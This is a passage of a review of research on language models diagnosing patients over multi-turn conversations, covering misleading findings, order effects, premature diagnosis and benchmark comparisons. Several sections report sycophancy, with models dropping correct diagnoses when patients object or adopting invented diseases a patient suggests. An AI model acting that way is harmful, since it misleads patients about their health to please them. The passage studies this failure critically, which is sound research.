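A finding can be accurate and still favour the wrong illness. Feng and colleagues tested the effect of such findings in 318 cases from MedEVM, their test that presents one observation per turn. For each case they picked a wrong diagnosis and wrote two extra findings that supported it, one weakly and one strongly. For the man with a fungus ball in his ear, for example, they added a pressure test that suggested fluid behind the eardrum. Three other language models checked that the original decisive observation, a tissue sample showing fungal threads, still settled the diagnosis.

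When the extra finding came early in the case, accuracy was between 1.0 and 26.7 percentage points lower with the strong version than with the weak one, depending on the model. The models also chose the wrong diagnosis supported by the finding 3 to 35 percentage points more often. There was no comparison with the unaltered cases, so a misleading finding may reduce accuracy by more than these figures show. Qwen3.6-27B lost the most accuracy and Qwen3-8B the least, but Qwen3-8B had little to lose because it usually answers very early and with accuracy close to chance.

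In MedEVM, the first answer ends the case, so a model that answered "fluid behind the eardrum" before the tissue sample arrived had no chance to correct itself. The loss of accuracy therefore doesn't show that the models failed to revise their diagnoses. The pressure test supports fluid behind the eardrum, so under Bayes' rule a model should give that diagnosis more weight at first.

Feng and colleagues tracked the probability that the models gave each diagnosis in separate conversations that continued to the end of the case. Just after an early finding, the strong version had raised the probability of the wrong diagnosis by 11 to 25 percentage points more than the weak one. After the models had received all the evidence, the difference was still 4 to 13 points, so later observations had removed about 40% to 70% of the effect, depending on the model.

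The clearest failure came when the misleading finding arrived after the decisive one. In the ambulance example, stroke has a probability of 2% after the glucose reading. A further finding that is three times as common in stroke as in the other two conditions should raise that only to about 6%. In MedEVM, a strong misleading finding placed just after the decisive one raised the probability of the wrong diagnosis by a median of 26 points more than a weak misleading finding did across the nine models, compared with 20 points when the misleading finding came early. By the end of the case, the models ranked the correct diagnosis first 4 to 18 points less often with the strong misleading finding than with the weak one.

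The models responded to decisive evidence but did not give it enough weight against what came next. In cases that a model had originally answered too early, Feng and colleagues also measured its preferences just before and just after the decisive observation. That single observation raised the probability of the correct diagnosis by 25 to 33 percentage points on average.

### Switching too much and too little

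The same model can change right answers too often and wrong answers too rarely. In MINT, Qwen2.5-3B abandoned 44% of its right first answers but corrected only 15% of its wrong ones. OLMo-2-7B changed its answer in nearly every case but finished slightly less accurate than it began.

MedGemma-1.5-4B had the opposite problem on the same cases. Only 32% of its first answers were right, yet it changed its answer in just 8.4% of cases and corrected 3% of its errors. It scored 68% when it received the whole case at once, so it could have solved many of the cases it left wrong. MINT's rule that a waiting model must repeat its earlier answer may have made the problem worse, although GPT-5-mini corrected most of its errors under the same rule.

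GPT-5-mini and o4-mini had neither problem to a serious degree in MINT. But MINT's cases are short and come from exam questions, where most details are included for a reason. The ambulance dialogues are much longer and less tidy, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model dropped correct first diagnoses in them. Nobody has run GPT-5-mini on those dialogues or that Qwen3 model on MINT, so the difference could come from the models, the conversations or both.

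Ling's results are compatible with either fault. A model that switches to a different wrong diagnosis at every step and a model that keeps the same wrong diagnosis throughout would both have a wrong-to-wrong rate of 100%. To tell them apart, someone would have to judge which pairs of recorded diagnoses name the same illness. Comparing the wording isn't enough, because when Ling repeated the same question with the same evidence, the two answers had the same wording only 41.6% of the time, although they were both right or both wrong 89.4% of the time.

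## When the diagnosis changes without new medical information

A model can also change its diagnosis without new information about the patient, for example when the same findings arrive in a different order or the patient asks, "Are you sure?" Some of these changes are due to chance, because language models usually generate replies with some randomness and a small difference in wording can change a close decision. Others are due to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer would reduce the changes due to chance but not those due to sycophancy.

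### The same findings in a different order

Under Bayes' rule, the order of findings makes no difference. Suppose the paramedic in the ambulance finds no facial droop and also measures a blood glucose of 38. Multiplying the invented starting probabilities by the chances of both findings gives about 98% for low blood sugar and 1% each for stroke and overdose, whichever finding comes first. (This assumes that, for a given cause, one finding doesn't affect the chance of the other.)

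Feng and colleagues tested whether the order of observations affects the outcome in MedEVM, where the first answer ends the case. They shuffled the observations before the sufficiency boundary in up to four ways per case and left the rest in place. In 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons between two orders, depending on the model, the model gave a different diagnosis or answered in only one of the orders.

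Those figures overstate the effect of order alone. A model that answers at turn 10 has seen a different set of ten observations after the shuffle, so part of the change comes from answering early. When the model reached the boundary in both orders, and so had seen the same observations, the outcome differed in 3.6% to 20.6% of comparisons. The lowest figure, for Qwen3-8B, comes from only seven cases because that model nearly always answers before the boundary.

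Feng and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the model gave the ten diagnoses at the boundary in each order. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities, P and Q, lie from their average, M:

JSD = ½ × sum of P(y) × ln(P(y) / M(y)) + ½ × sum of Q(y) × ln(Q(y) / M(y))

The measure is 0 when the two sets are identical and about 0.69 when they have nothing in common. The models' averages ranged from 0.009 to 0.044. With only two possible diagnoses, a shift from 80/20 to 68/32 gives 0.009, and a shift from 80/20 to 52/48 gives 0.045. The averages may combine many cases that hardly moved with a few that moved a lot.

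Similar probabilities can lead to different outcomes because the model also has to decide whether to answer. It might give a fungus ball 75% in both orders, but answer in one and wait in the other. If it waits, it may later favor a different diagnosis or never answer. The outcomes differed most for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the two Kimi models, which were also the models that most often never answered. A small change in probability can also put a different diagnosis first, such as when the leading one drops from 52% to 48%.

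### Filler and relabelled options

In another test, Feng and colleagues made two copies of a partly completed case. They repeated an earlier observation in one copy and added an irrelevant sentence, such as "The weather is sunny today," to the other. The model's next response differed between the copies in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, most often for Qwen3-8B. They also reassigned the letters A to J among the candidate diagnoses without changing the order of the list. This changed the final outcome in 9.7% to 28.8% of cases.

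Sycophancy can't explain any of these changes, because nobody in the conversation suggested or disputed a diagnosis. The changes show that the models are unstable, but not how much of the instability comes from the altered text. Measuring that would also require rerunning the identical text, since some outcomes might have changed anyway.

### When the patient accepts the diagnosis

In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases from MedQA and DiagnosisArena, a collection of harder case reports. The first message gave the whole case in the patient's voice. The model ranked its five most likely diagnoses and rated its confidence in each from 1 to 5. Another language model, playing the patient, then sent three more messages that added no symptoms or test results.

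In one version, the patient accepted the diagnosis and asked only practical questions. In another, the patient expressed doubt but suggested no alternative. In the remaining versions, the patient believed a particular diagnosis was correct. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the leading diagnosis had changed by the end.

| Model | Practical questions | Doubt only | Patient believes a close wrong diagnosis | Patient believes an invented disease |
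|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 76.4 | 59.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.2 | 63.3 | 41.5 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.5 | 78.6 | 65.2 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 95.1 | 80.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.6 | 48.2 | 39.9 | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.9 | 48.4 | 29.5 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.2 | 91.5 | 79.2 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5.5 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 15.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 4.7 | 40.5 | 48.3 | 30.8 |

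The rate at which a model changes its diagnosis after practical questions is a baseline to subtract before attributing changes to pressure. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its diagnosis in 24.0% of conversations when the patient believed in an invented disease and in 20.2% when the patient accepted its diagnosis, so the false belief added only 3.8 percentage points. For Mistral-7B, the same belief added 0.6 points. Mistral-7B's diagnoses change whatever the patient says, so without the baseline it would seem to be among the models most easily swayed by patients. The subtraction doesn't show that Mistral-7B resists pressure, however, because only about 40% of its diagnoses stayed the same after the practical questions.

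Some of the baseline may come from differences in wording. Manoranjan and colleagues used a medical vocabulary, and a program that measures similarity between terms, to decide whether two names meant the same illness. Comparing names outside that vocabulary as plain text would have raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of change on DiagnosisArena by 22.2 points. Any rewording that the program missed would still count as a change.

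The baseline could also be too low, because a patient who accepts a diagnosis may make the model more likely to keep it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used a stricter comparison, replaying each conversation with only the user's line deleted. They studied moral judgements and arithmetic, not diagnosis, but found that support from the user could make a model keep an answer it would otherwise have dropped. If the same happens in diagnosis, an agreeable patient would prevent some changes that would have happened by chance, making the effect of pressure look larger than it is.

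### When the patient objects

Doubt alone changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average, 48.7 percentage points more than the practical questions did. The patient expressing doubt had only a vague feeling that something was wrong. That might be a good reason for a doctor to check the case again, but it isn't evidence for any other illness.

When the patient did believe in a diagnosis, Manoranjan and colleagues varied how wrong it was:

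- the correct diagnosis
- a close wrong alternative, taken from the answer options for the case
- a real disease that shared no recorded symptoms with the case
- a problem with an unrelated organ
- an invented disease, such as "Avernex syndrome"

The patients also argued in four different ways. One had been reading health websites, one was frightened of the model's diagnosis, one had consulted other chatbots, and one claimed to have a rare disease that doctors kept dismissing. The models adopted the close wrong alternative as their leading diagnosis in 32.1% of conversations. The average across the three kinds of wrong disease was 23.2%. This excludes the unrelated organ, which no model listed as a diagnosis. The patient who claimed a rare disease was the most persuasive, at 43.0%.

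In one case, a 60-year-old man who had worked in glass manufacturing for 20 years was short of breath. His chest X-ray showed scarring and the eggshell-like calcium deposits typical of silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling silica dust. Gemma-3-27B diagnosed silicosis with the highest confidence. The patient then said that silicosis would destroy his life and asked whether he could have "Vorliera syndrome" instead, a disease that doesn't exist. The model immediately moved Vorliera syndrome to the top of its list of diagnoses, and a turn later gave it the highest confidence.

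Adopting an invented disease as the diagnosis is the clearest sign of sycophancy in this study, because a model is very unlikely to produce the invented name by chance. Gemma-3-27B did this in 50.0% of conversations, MedGemma-27B in 26.2%, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

In eight of the nine models, doubt alone changed the diagnosis more often than a close but wrong suggestion did, possibly because a model can check a named disease against the case and reject it, while a bare objection shows only that the patient doesn't accept the first answer. When a model does change its answer, naming an alternative strongly affects which answer it switches to. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026), which tested three small models mostly on general knowledge and mathematics, naming an answer in the objection raised the share of replies that matched it by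 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points.

These changes rarely helped. On the MedQA cases, a patient with a wrong belief led a model from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in only 0.9% of conversations. Suggesting a wrong diagnosis close to the correct one lowered accuracy by 11.3 to 31.9 percentage points. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in question answering. Objections without an argument made models abandon correct answers, but neither these objections nor asking the question again led them to correct wrong ones.

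### Diagnoses that models had rated most confident

Models abandoned many diagnoses they had rated 5 out of 5. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped 6.6% of these after practical questions, 42.0% after doubt alone and 18.9% when the patient named a diagnosis or an organ. Across the nine models, the share dropped after doubt alone ranged from 26.7% for MedGemma-27B to 93.5% for Llama-3.1-8B.

A rating of 5 means little here because every model rated at least 95% of its leading diagnoses 4 or 5. Manoranjan and colleagues therefore also used token probabilities to measure certainty in six open models on the MedQA cases. For each model, they compared the fifth of conversations in which it was most certain with the fifth in which it was least certain. The figures are the average percentages of leading diagnoses that the models abandoned.

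| Patient's messages | Most certain | Least certain |
|---|---|---|
| Practical questions | 2.0 | 12.9 |
| Doubt only | 46.0 | 75.3 |
| A wrong belief | 40.7 | 48.9 |

Chance should mostly change diagnoses that are only slightly ahead of the alternatives, and the changes after practical questions fit this pattern well. But a patient's wrong belief changed the most certain diagnoses almost as often as the least certain ones, which is hard to explain by chance and suggests sycophancy.

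### Stick or switch

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 17 models change their answers when a user suggests another one without argument or emotion. The multiple-choice questions came from MedQA, Indian medical entrance exams and difficult cases in medical journals. The model first chose between the right answer and one wrong option. At each later turn, the user offered another wrong option and asked whether the model would like to keep its answer or switch. The prompts were few-shot, meaning they included worked examples.

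Guo and colleagues measured three things. Positive conviction is the share of questions on which the model keeps the right answer through every turn. Negative conviction is the share on which it keeps choosing "none of the above" through every turn when the right answer is not among the options. Flexibility is how often a model that has chosen "none of the above" switches to the right answer when the user offers it. They compared this with how often it switches to a wrong one.

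On MedQA, the models averaged 57.4% when they were given all the options at once and 41.0% when the options came one at a time. Guo and colleagues call this loss the conversation tax. It was 17.2 points for Llama-3.1-70B but only 0.8 for GPT-5.2. Part of the loss can arise without sycophancy, because errors accumulate over turns. A model that makes the right choice 90% of the time at each turn will get through three turns without an error only 73% of the time, whatever causes the errors.

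"None of the above" was harder to keep as an answer. The models averaged 25.0% on this test, though GPT-5.2 scored 69.5%. Guo and colleagues report an average drop of 32.4 points from the single-question version, but their tables list identical starting scores for both tests. This is probably a mistake, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The flexibility test shows most clearly whether a model considers what the user suggests. On MedQA, GPT-5.2 switched to the right answer 93.1% of the time when the user suggested it, and to a suggested wrong answer 4.2% of the time. On the journal cases, GPT-4o switched to the right answer 94.4% of the time and to a wrong one 53.0% of the time, so it could distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent but accepted far too many wrong ones.

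On MedQA, the Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters switched to a suggested answer 47% to 49% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. Guo and colleagues call this blind switching and suggest that it comes from sycophancy. However, a model that simply went along with the user would accept nearly every suggestion, and these models accepted only about half.

Their conviction scores are also close to what coin tosses would produce. A model that tossed a coin at every turn would keep its original answer through three turns 12.5% of the time and through four turns 6.25%. On the entrance exams and journal cases, the three models scored between 12.1% and 13.5% on both kinds of conviction. On MedQA, they scored between 5.8% and 6.2%, which would match coin tossing over four turns if the questions had five options.

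This result is suspicious because the same models got 58% to 70% of the MedQA questions right when they saw all the options. Guo and colleagues also report that every model did even better with only two options, so these three should have done much better than a coin toss at the first turn. The pattern looks more like chance than sycophancy, and a technical fault, such as replies that the scoring program couldn't read, could explain it.

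### A user who becomes more certain

People often come to a chatbot with a diagnosis in mind and grow more attached to it as they read. Qin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When conviction outpaces evidence*, tested how this affects chatbots when adults suspect they have attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They wrote 24 scenarios, each with two five-turn versions that began with the same message. In one version, the user added clinically relevant facts, such as whether the problems had started in childhood. In the other, the user reported a positive online screening test, identified with ADHD content online, became more certain and finally asked the chatbot to confirm the diagnosis.

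The main measure was diagnostic boundary failure, in which a reply expresses more certainty than the information supports. The figures are percentages of replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao combined.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User adds clinical facts | 9.0 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 9.7 | 11.8 |
| User becomes more certain | 9.7 | 13.9 | 20.1 | 29.2 | 38.2 |

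When the user added clinical facts, the chatbots generally moved in the direction those facts supported. For example, they moved away from ADHD when poor sleep or anxiety became a better explanation. More turns alone therefore don't explain the rise in failures in the other version. The chatbots' earlier answers don't explain it either, because Qin and colleagues started a new chat at each turn and included only the user's messages.

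The first turn provides a partial check on chance, because the two versions contained identical text at that point and their failure rates differed by only 0.7 points. Qin and colleagues also ran the whole experiment twice, and the two runs agreed on whether a reply was a failure 87.5% to 93.3% of the time, depending on the chatbot. Individual replies therefore varied by chance, but this variation should go in both directions and wouldn't produce a steady rise of 28.5 points.

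But the two versions differed in more than the user's certainty. By the last turn, the prompts from the more certain user averaged 106 words and mentioned ADHD six times, while the others averaged 67 words and mentioned it about once. The screening result is also weak evidence that the user has ADHD, since Qin and colleagues cite figures suggesting that only 12% to 22% of people who test positive on one such screen have it. The results are good evidence that chatbots yield to a user's self-diagnosis, but not that growing certainty alone causes the whole effect.

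### A control that separates chance from sycophancy

To separate the two causes, researchers could stop a conversation just before the turn they want to study and continue it many times from that point. In some continuations, they would only ask for the diagnosis again, to measure how often it changes by chance. In others, they would add a neutral remark, an objection with no reason given, or a suggested diagnosis, using the same wording for right and wrong suggestions. The effect of the objection would be how much more often the diagnosis changes after it than after the neutral remark. Comparing how often the model adopts right and wrong suggestions would show whether their correctness affects its answer.

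Repeated runs are necessary even when temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) explains that cloud models can still give different replies to the same prompt. Small rounding differences in the hardware can change one token, and everything after it may then change too. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts on 14 commercial language model deployments. None gave the same output across repeats for every prompt, and 12 changed at least one assessment label.

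The number of repeats also matters. Gupta and colleagues drew 20 replies for each question, because a model that gives in 20% of the time will still keep its answer in its single most likely reply. With five random replies, researchers would miss this behaviour about a third of the time, compared with about 1% with 20.

Researchers also need to know whether the answer in the stopped conversation is the one the model usually gives. Huang and Zhang sometimes replayed conversations that contained a model's less common answer. When the user then confidently stated the opposite view, nine of ten models returned to their usual answer 32.5 to 76.8 points more often than without that statement. They did so almost as often whatever the user said.

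The same could happen with a diagnosis. Suppose a model diagnoses low blood sugar in 18 of 20 runs, but the researchers happen to test a run in which it diagnosed stroke. If the patient objects and the model switches to low blood sugar, the objection will seem to have changed its diagnosis, when the model has only returned to its usual answer. Manoranjan and colleagues ran every conversation five times, so their records could already show roughly which first diagnoses were unusual.

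## Whether the failures persist across model families and sizes

A larger or newer model may know more medicine without being any better at waiting for enough evidence before it diagnoses. Three tests include different sizes of the same model family and version. *EMSDialog* (Ge and colleagues) and MINT (Fang and colleagues) measured how often the first diagnosis was right, and MedEVM (Feng and colleagues) measured how often models answered before the evidence was sufficient.

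| Test | Measure | Models (billions of parameters) | Result, smallest model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged ambulance calls | First diagnosis correct | Qwen3 (0.6, 4, 32) | 0%, 38%, 64% |
| MINT, MedQA cases | First answer correct | Med42 (8, 70) | 38.7%, 38.5% |
| MedEVM | Answered too early | Qwen3 (8, 14, 32, 235) | 99.1%, 78.6%, 35.3%, 49.7% |

### Larger models in the same family

On the ambulance calls, each larger Qwen3 model was much more accurate. In MINT, the two Med42 models did equally badly on their first answers, although the larger one got 86.3% of the MedQA cases right when it saw the whole case at once, against 72.5% for the smaller one. The larger model's extra knowledge didn't help its first answers because it gave nearly all of them before it had any information about the patient. By the end of the case, its accuracy was 68.3%, against 48.9% for the smaller model.

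The 235-billion-parameter model in the MedEVM series uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, so the last step in the series isn't a clean comparison of size.

Larger Qwen3 models lost more accuracy than smaller ones when Feng and colleagues made an early misleading finding stronger. From smallest to largest, the four models lost 1.0, 7.2, 12.3 and 19.6 percentage points. This is partly because the larger models had more correct answers to lose. But the stronger finding also raised the probability they gave to the wrong diagnosis by about 18 points each, compared with 11 points for the smallest model.

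Larger models lost less accuracy when the patient favoured a wrong diagnosis. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, had a language model play patients from 1,273 MedQA cases. In one version, the patient favoured a wrong diagnosis, stressed the findings that fitted it and played down the rest. Google's three Gemini 1.5 models, from least to most capable, scored 25.8, 19.5 and 7.0 points lower with this patient than with an ordinary one. GPT-4o-mini lost 22.0 points and the larger GPT-4o lost 8.5. GPT-3.5 fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options.

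Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of the errors matched the diagnosis the patient favoured. This is weak evidence, because each question has three wrong options, so about a third of errors would match by chance. The drop in accuracy is more convincing. The drop doesn't conflict with the MedEVM result, since a test result is evidence about the illness even when it is misleading, while a patient's opinion is much weaker evidence.

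### Recent models on the ambulance calls

In *DoC*, Ge and colleagues tested five models, none trained for this task, on the 60 ambulance dialogues. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, both from the second half of 2026, and Doctor-R1-8B, which its developers had trained to question patients. All five could defer explicitly and ran with thinking mode off. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

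| Model | First-commit accuracy | Accuracy at the end | First-correct earliness | Post-commit error | Edit overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.6 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 86.6 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8 | 66.1 | 62.8 | 26.1 | 47.0 |
| Doctor-R1-8B | 64.4 | 59.4 | 69.9 | 28.2 | 49.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.8 | 80.0 | 71.5 | 17.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 75.0 | 81.1 | 75.5 | 18.1 | 38.5 |

Both failures persist in the two recent models, though they are smaller. Claude Opus 5 failed to give a correct first diagnosis in about one in six dialogues, and GPT-6 Sol in one in four. The two differ by about five dialogues, which is too few to say which model is better.

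Claude Opus 5 also abandoned correct diagnoses. Its wrong first diagnoses can account for at most 17 of its 34 points of edit overhead, so it must have abandoned a correct first diagnosis, at least temporarily, in 16% or more of the dialogues. In some of these it may have gone back to deferring, which *DoC* also counts as a change, rather than switching to another diagnosis.

Claude Opus 5 was slightly less accurate at the end of the conversation than at its first diagnosis, while GPT-6 Sol's accuracy rose by six points. The clinician who read the same transcripts, a certified emergency medical technician, improved far more, from 68.3% of dialogues correct at the first diagnosis to 90.0% at the final one. The clinician's post-commit error was 20.1%, slightly higher than that of the two recent models.

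The clinician also committed too early in many dialogues and was less accurate at that point than Claude Opus 5, but made much better use of the rest of the dialogue. These results come from one person on 60 transcripts, and they may understate what a clinician could do at the scene, because crews don't say everything they see. Ge and colleagues suggest that this unspoken information may explain some of the six final diagnoses that differed from the labels.

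The recent models still guessed even when explicitly allowed to defer. Ge and colleagues disabled deferring, asked each model for its best diagnosis at every point, and compared these answers with the model's original decisions. When the best diagnosis was wrong, Claude Opus 5 had originally deferred only 32.5% of the time and GPT-6 Sol only 22.9%. When the models had deferred, their best diagnosis was wrong 68.4% and 78.2% of the time, respectively, compared with about 36% over all decisions. The models therefore tended to defer when they would have been wrong, but did so too rarely to avoid most wrong answers. These percentages pool all the decisions in one run, so longer dialogues count for more.

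The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, had a different problem. In about half of the dialogues, it either never committed to a diagnosis or first did so after the crew had said the diagnosis aloud, and it was still nearly always wrong.

### The same models on history-taking interviews

Ge and colleagues also used 69 interviews from MediTOD, a collection of conversations from exams in which doctors practise taking a patient's history. All the patients have respiratory complaints, and the models choose from 33 diagnoses. The figures are again percentages.

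| Model | First-commit accuracy | Accuracy at the end | First-correct earliness | Post-commit error | Edit overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.9 | 14.0 | 5.5 | 88.0 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.7 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 72.8 | 80.2 |
| Doctor-R1-8B | 32.4 | 41.5 | 28.5 | 72.3 | 82.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.6 | 55.6 | 36.3 | 52.7 | 68.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48.8 | 51.7 | 38.2 | 53.9 | 74.2 |

After their first commitment, even the two recent models failed to give the correct diagnosis more than half the time. Answering too early explains little of this, since Claude Opus 5 was right in only 55.6% of the interviews after reading them to the end, and waiting would have improved its accuracy by just two percentage points. The list of diagnoses includes COVID-19, throat infections and viral colds, which are hard to distinguish using a description of symptoms. Even the models that Ge and colleagues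 trained for the task reached no more than 59.4% accuracy at the end of the interviews.

Answering early reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy much more. Its first diagnosis was right in 21.7% of the interviews and its last in 39.6%, so it often committed to a diagnosis before it had the information it needed. On these harder conversations, small models do worse than large ones partly because they commit too early.

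The recent models' high edit overhead is harder to interpret because about half of their first diagnoses were wrong and the measure also penalises wrong answers that never change.

### How much the set-up matters

Qwen3-4B's first-commit accuracy on the ambulance calls was 35 points higher in *DoC* than in *EMSDialog*, after Ge and colleagues added an option to defer and made other changes to the test. Within *EMSDialog*, increasing model size from 4 to 32 billion parameters raised first-commit accuracy by only 26 points. The way researchers elicit a diagnosis can therefore matter as much as model size, and scores from different studies are a poor basis for ranking models. The 4-billion-parameter model in *DoC* outscored the 32-billion-parameter one in *EMSDialog*, but the larger model would probably have scored higher under the same conditions.

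Even with a better set-up, the small model doesn't match a large one. Qwen3-4B came within about two points of GPT-6 Sol on first-commit accuracy, but on the score that weights each diagnosis equally, it got 43%, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 5 and 75% for GPT-6 Sol.

Feng and colleagues' results for the same model can also vary a lot between experiments. In their main MedEVM experiment, Kimi K2.6 answered too early in 17.0% of cases and never answered in 31%. When they used it as the baseline in a later experiment on the same benchmark, it answered too early in 49.6% and never answered in 5.3%. Qwen3-32B's rate of early answers hardly changed, from 35.3% to 36.0%. With about a thousand cases, Kimi's shift is too large to be chance, and it probably comes from some difference in how the researchers ran the model.

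### Newer versions

In MedEVM, accuracy rose by about 14 points from Qwen3-32B to the newer, similarly sized Qwen3.8-27B, but the share of early answers hardly changed. Early answering also barely changed from Kimi K2.5 to K2.6.

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 models from several generations on 333 cases that more than 35 clinicians helped to write and evaluate. In each case, the model has up to 32 steps to question a simulated patient, order tests and record a diagnosis. Newer models generally diagnosed more patients correctly, with GPT-4o at 66.4%, GPT-5.1 at 73.9%, GPT-5.4 at 80.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 87.4%. Accuracy also rose with size among the three versions of GPT-4.1, from 55.6% for nano to 71.2% for mini and 74.2% for the full model.

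Thoroughness improved less steadily. Fang and colleagues also counted how often a model made the right diagnosis, asked every question and took every action that the clinicians had required. GPT-5.4 did all three in 23.4% of cases, the newer GPT-5.5 in 16.8% and GPT-6 Astra in 24.3%. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 29.4%, although it made the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases.

GPT-5.3-codex shows the gap most clearly, as it diagnosed 84.4% of the patients correctly but carried out all the required actions in only 8.7% of cases. This resembles premature closure in doctors, who may also be right without having checked the alternatives. But the scoring is based on the exact name of each required tool, so a model fails if it gets the same information through a tool with another name.

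### When the model only has to listen

Models are only slightly less accurate in conversation than when given the complete case at once, provided they don't have to find the facts themselves. In MINT, models that received the case in pieces and saw the question last scored on average 4.1 points below their full-case accuracy.

Zuo and colleagues found much the same with six older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. After three rounds of conversation with an ordinary patient, each model's accuracy was within 6 points of its score on the written question. The patient described the case in detail at the start, so the models had little left to ask. The models also gave their diagnosis only after the conversation ended, so they could not answer too early.

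The biased patients reduced accuracy far more than conversation itself did, but not by withholding information. When Zuo and colleagues passed the finished consultations to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, accuracy rose by about 10 to 39 points for most of the models, so the transcripts must have contained enough information for many of the diagnoses the first model had missed.

### When the model also has to ask

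In *Hx2Dx*, Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters in which models had to gather the information themselves. A model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint, then has up to 50 turns to question the patient and request examinations and tests. The patient answers only what the model asks, and test results come only from the original report. For comparison, each model also received all the information at once.

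The table gives the percentage of diagnoses that were correct or partly correct. For the last column, every model made its diagnosis from the conversations conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash, the best performer.

| Model | Complete case | Own conversation | Loss in points | GLM's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9 | 47.4 | 36.5 | 56.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7 | 54.4 | 25.3 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1 | 50.3 | 24.8 | 54.1 |
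| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7 | 38.5 | 36.2 | 52.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9 | 23.6 | 34.3 | 48.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1 | 21.9 | 34.2 | 45.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 25.7 | 29.4 | 44.9 |

Every model lost at least 24 points, and the model that did best on complete cases lost the most. Across families, total size predicted performance poorly. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, did about as well in conversation as Ministral 8B. GLM 5.3 Flash, with 321 billion, did slightly better than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 763 billion.

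Every other model did better when given GLM's conversations. The three weakest recovered about two thirds of what they had lost. Much of their trouble therefore came from the questions they had asked and the tests they had ordered. Ravenda and colleagues conclude that models are better at reasoning about evidence than at gathering it. The experiment may exaggerate this difference a little, because the conversations also included GLM's written interpretation of scans and other images, which could have helped weaker models too.

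Early answers don't seem to explain most of the loss. Conversations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than those that ended in a right one, and for most models slightly longer. GPT-6 Luna used nearly all of its 50 turns and still lost 36.5 points.

The complete cases also set a very high standard for comparison because they contain every test result in the report, including biopsies that may settle the diagnosis. Some of the reports date back to 1992, and the models may have seen them in training. A published case is probably easier to recognise from the full text than from a conversation, which would make the loss look larger.

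### When conversation helps

In KlinikeBench, some models did better in conversation than with a single message. The single message contains only what a patient might provide on arrival, such as symptoms, medical history and medications. A model that talks to the patient can learn more and order tests. The table shows the five models for which Fang and colleagues report the comparison. The last two columns give the share of required questions each model asked and the share of cases in which it carried out every required action.

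| Model | Correct from one message | Correct in conversation | Required questions asked | All actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 80.2 | 73.5 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 65.2 | 73.9 | 80.6 | 35.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.0 | 51.4 | 68.6 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 63.9 | 29.4 | 87.8 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 64.2 | 18.0 | 81.3 | 9.3 |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-pro started only about three points apart, but GPT-5.4 gained 12.9 points and DeepSeek-v4-pro lost 34.5. DeepSeek-v4-pro asked more of the required questions than GPT-5.4, so poor questioning doesn't explain the difference. Missing tests don't seem to be enough to explain it either, because GPT-5.3-codex carried out even fewer of the required actions and was still usually right.

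The models had to type commands in a set format to run the encounter, then enter another command to record the diagnosis. DeepSeek-v4-pro may have handled this badly or run out of steps, so the cause may have little to do with medicine. Fang and colleagues tried higher step limits with five other models but not with DeepSeek.

The model families that do well in conversation also differ between the two tests. In KlinikeBench, DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.1 were the worst of the 31 at diagnosis, with 18% to 29% correct. In Hx2Dx, newer models from the same two families came first and second, ahead of models from OpenAI and Google. The newer versions may be better, but the tests also use different cases, tools and commands, and nobody has run the same versions on both.

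## What happens when models are made or trained to wait

Getting a model to wait also tests why it answers early. Its accuracy should rise if it knows enough medicine but answers before it has enough information, and should improve little if it answers early because it doesn't know enough medicine. Some researchers have controlled when an existing model may answer, while others have trained a model to defer.

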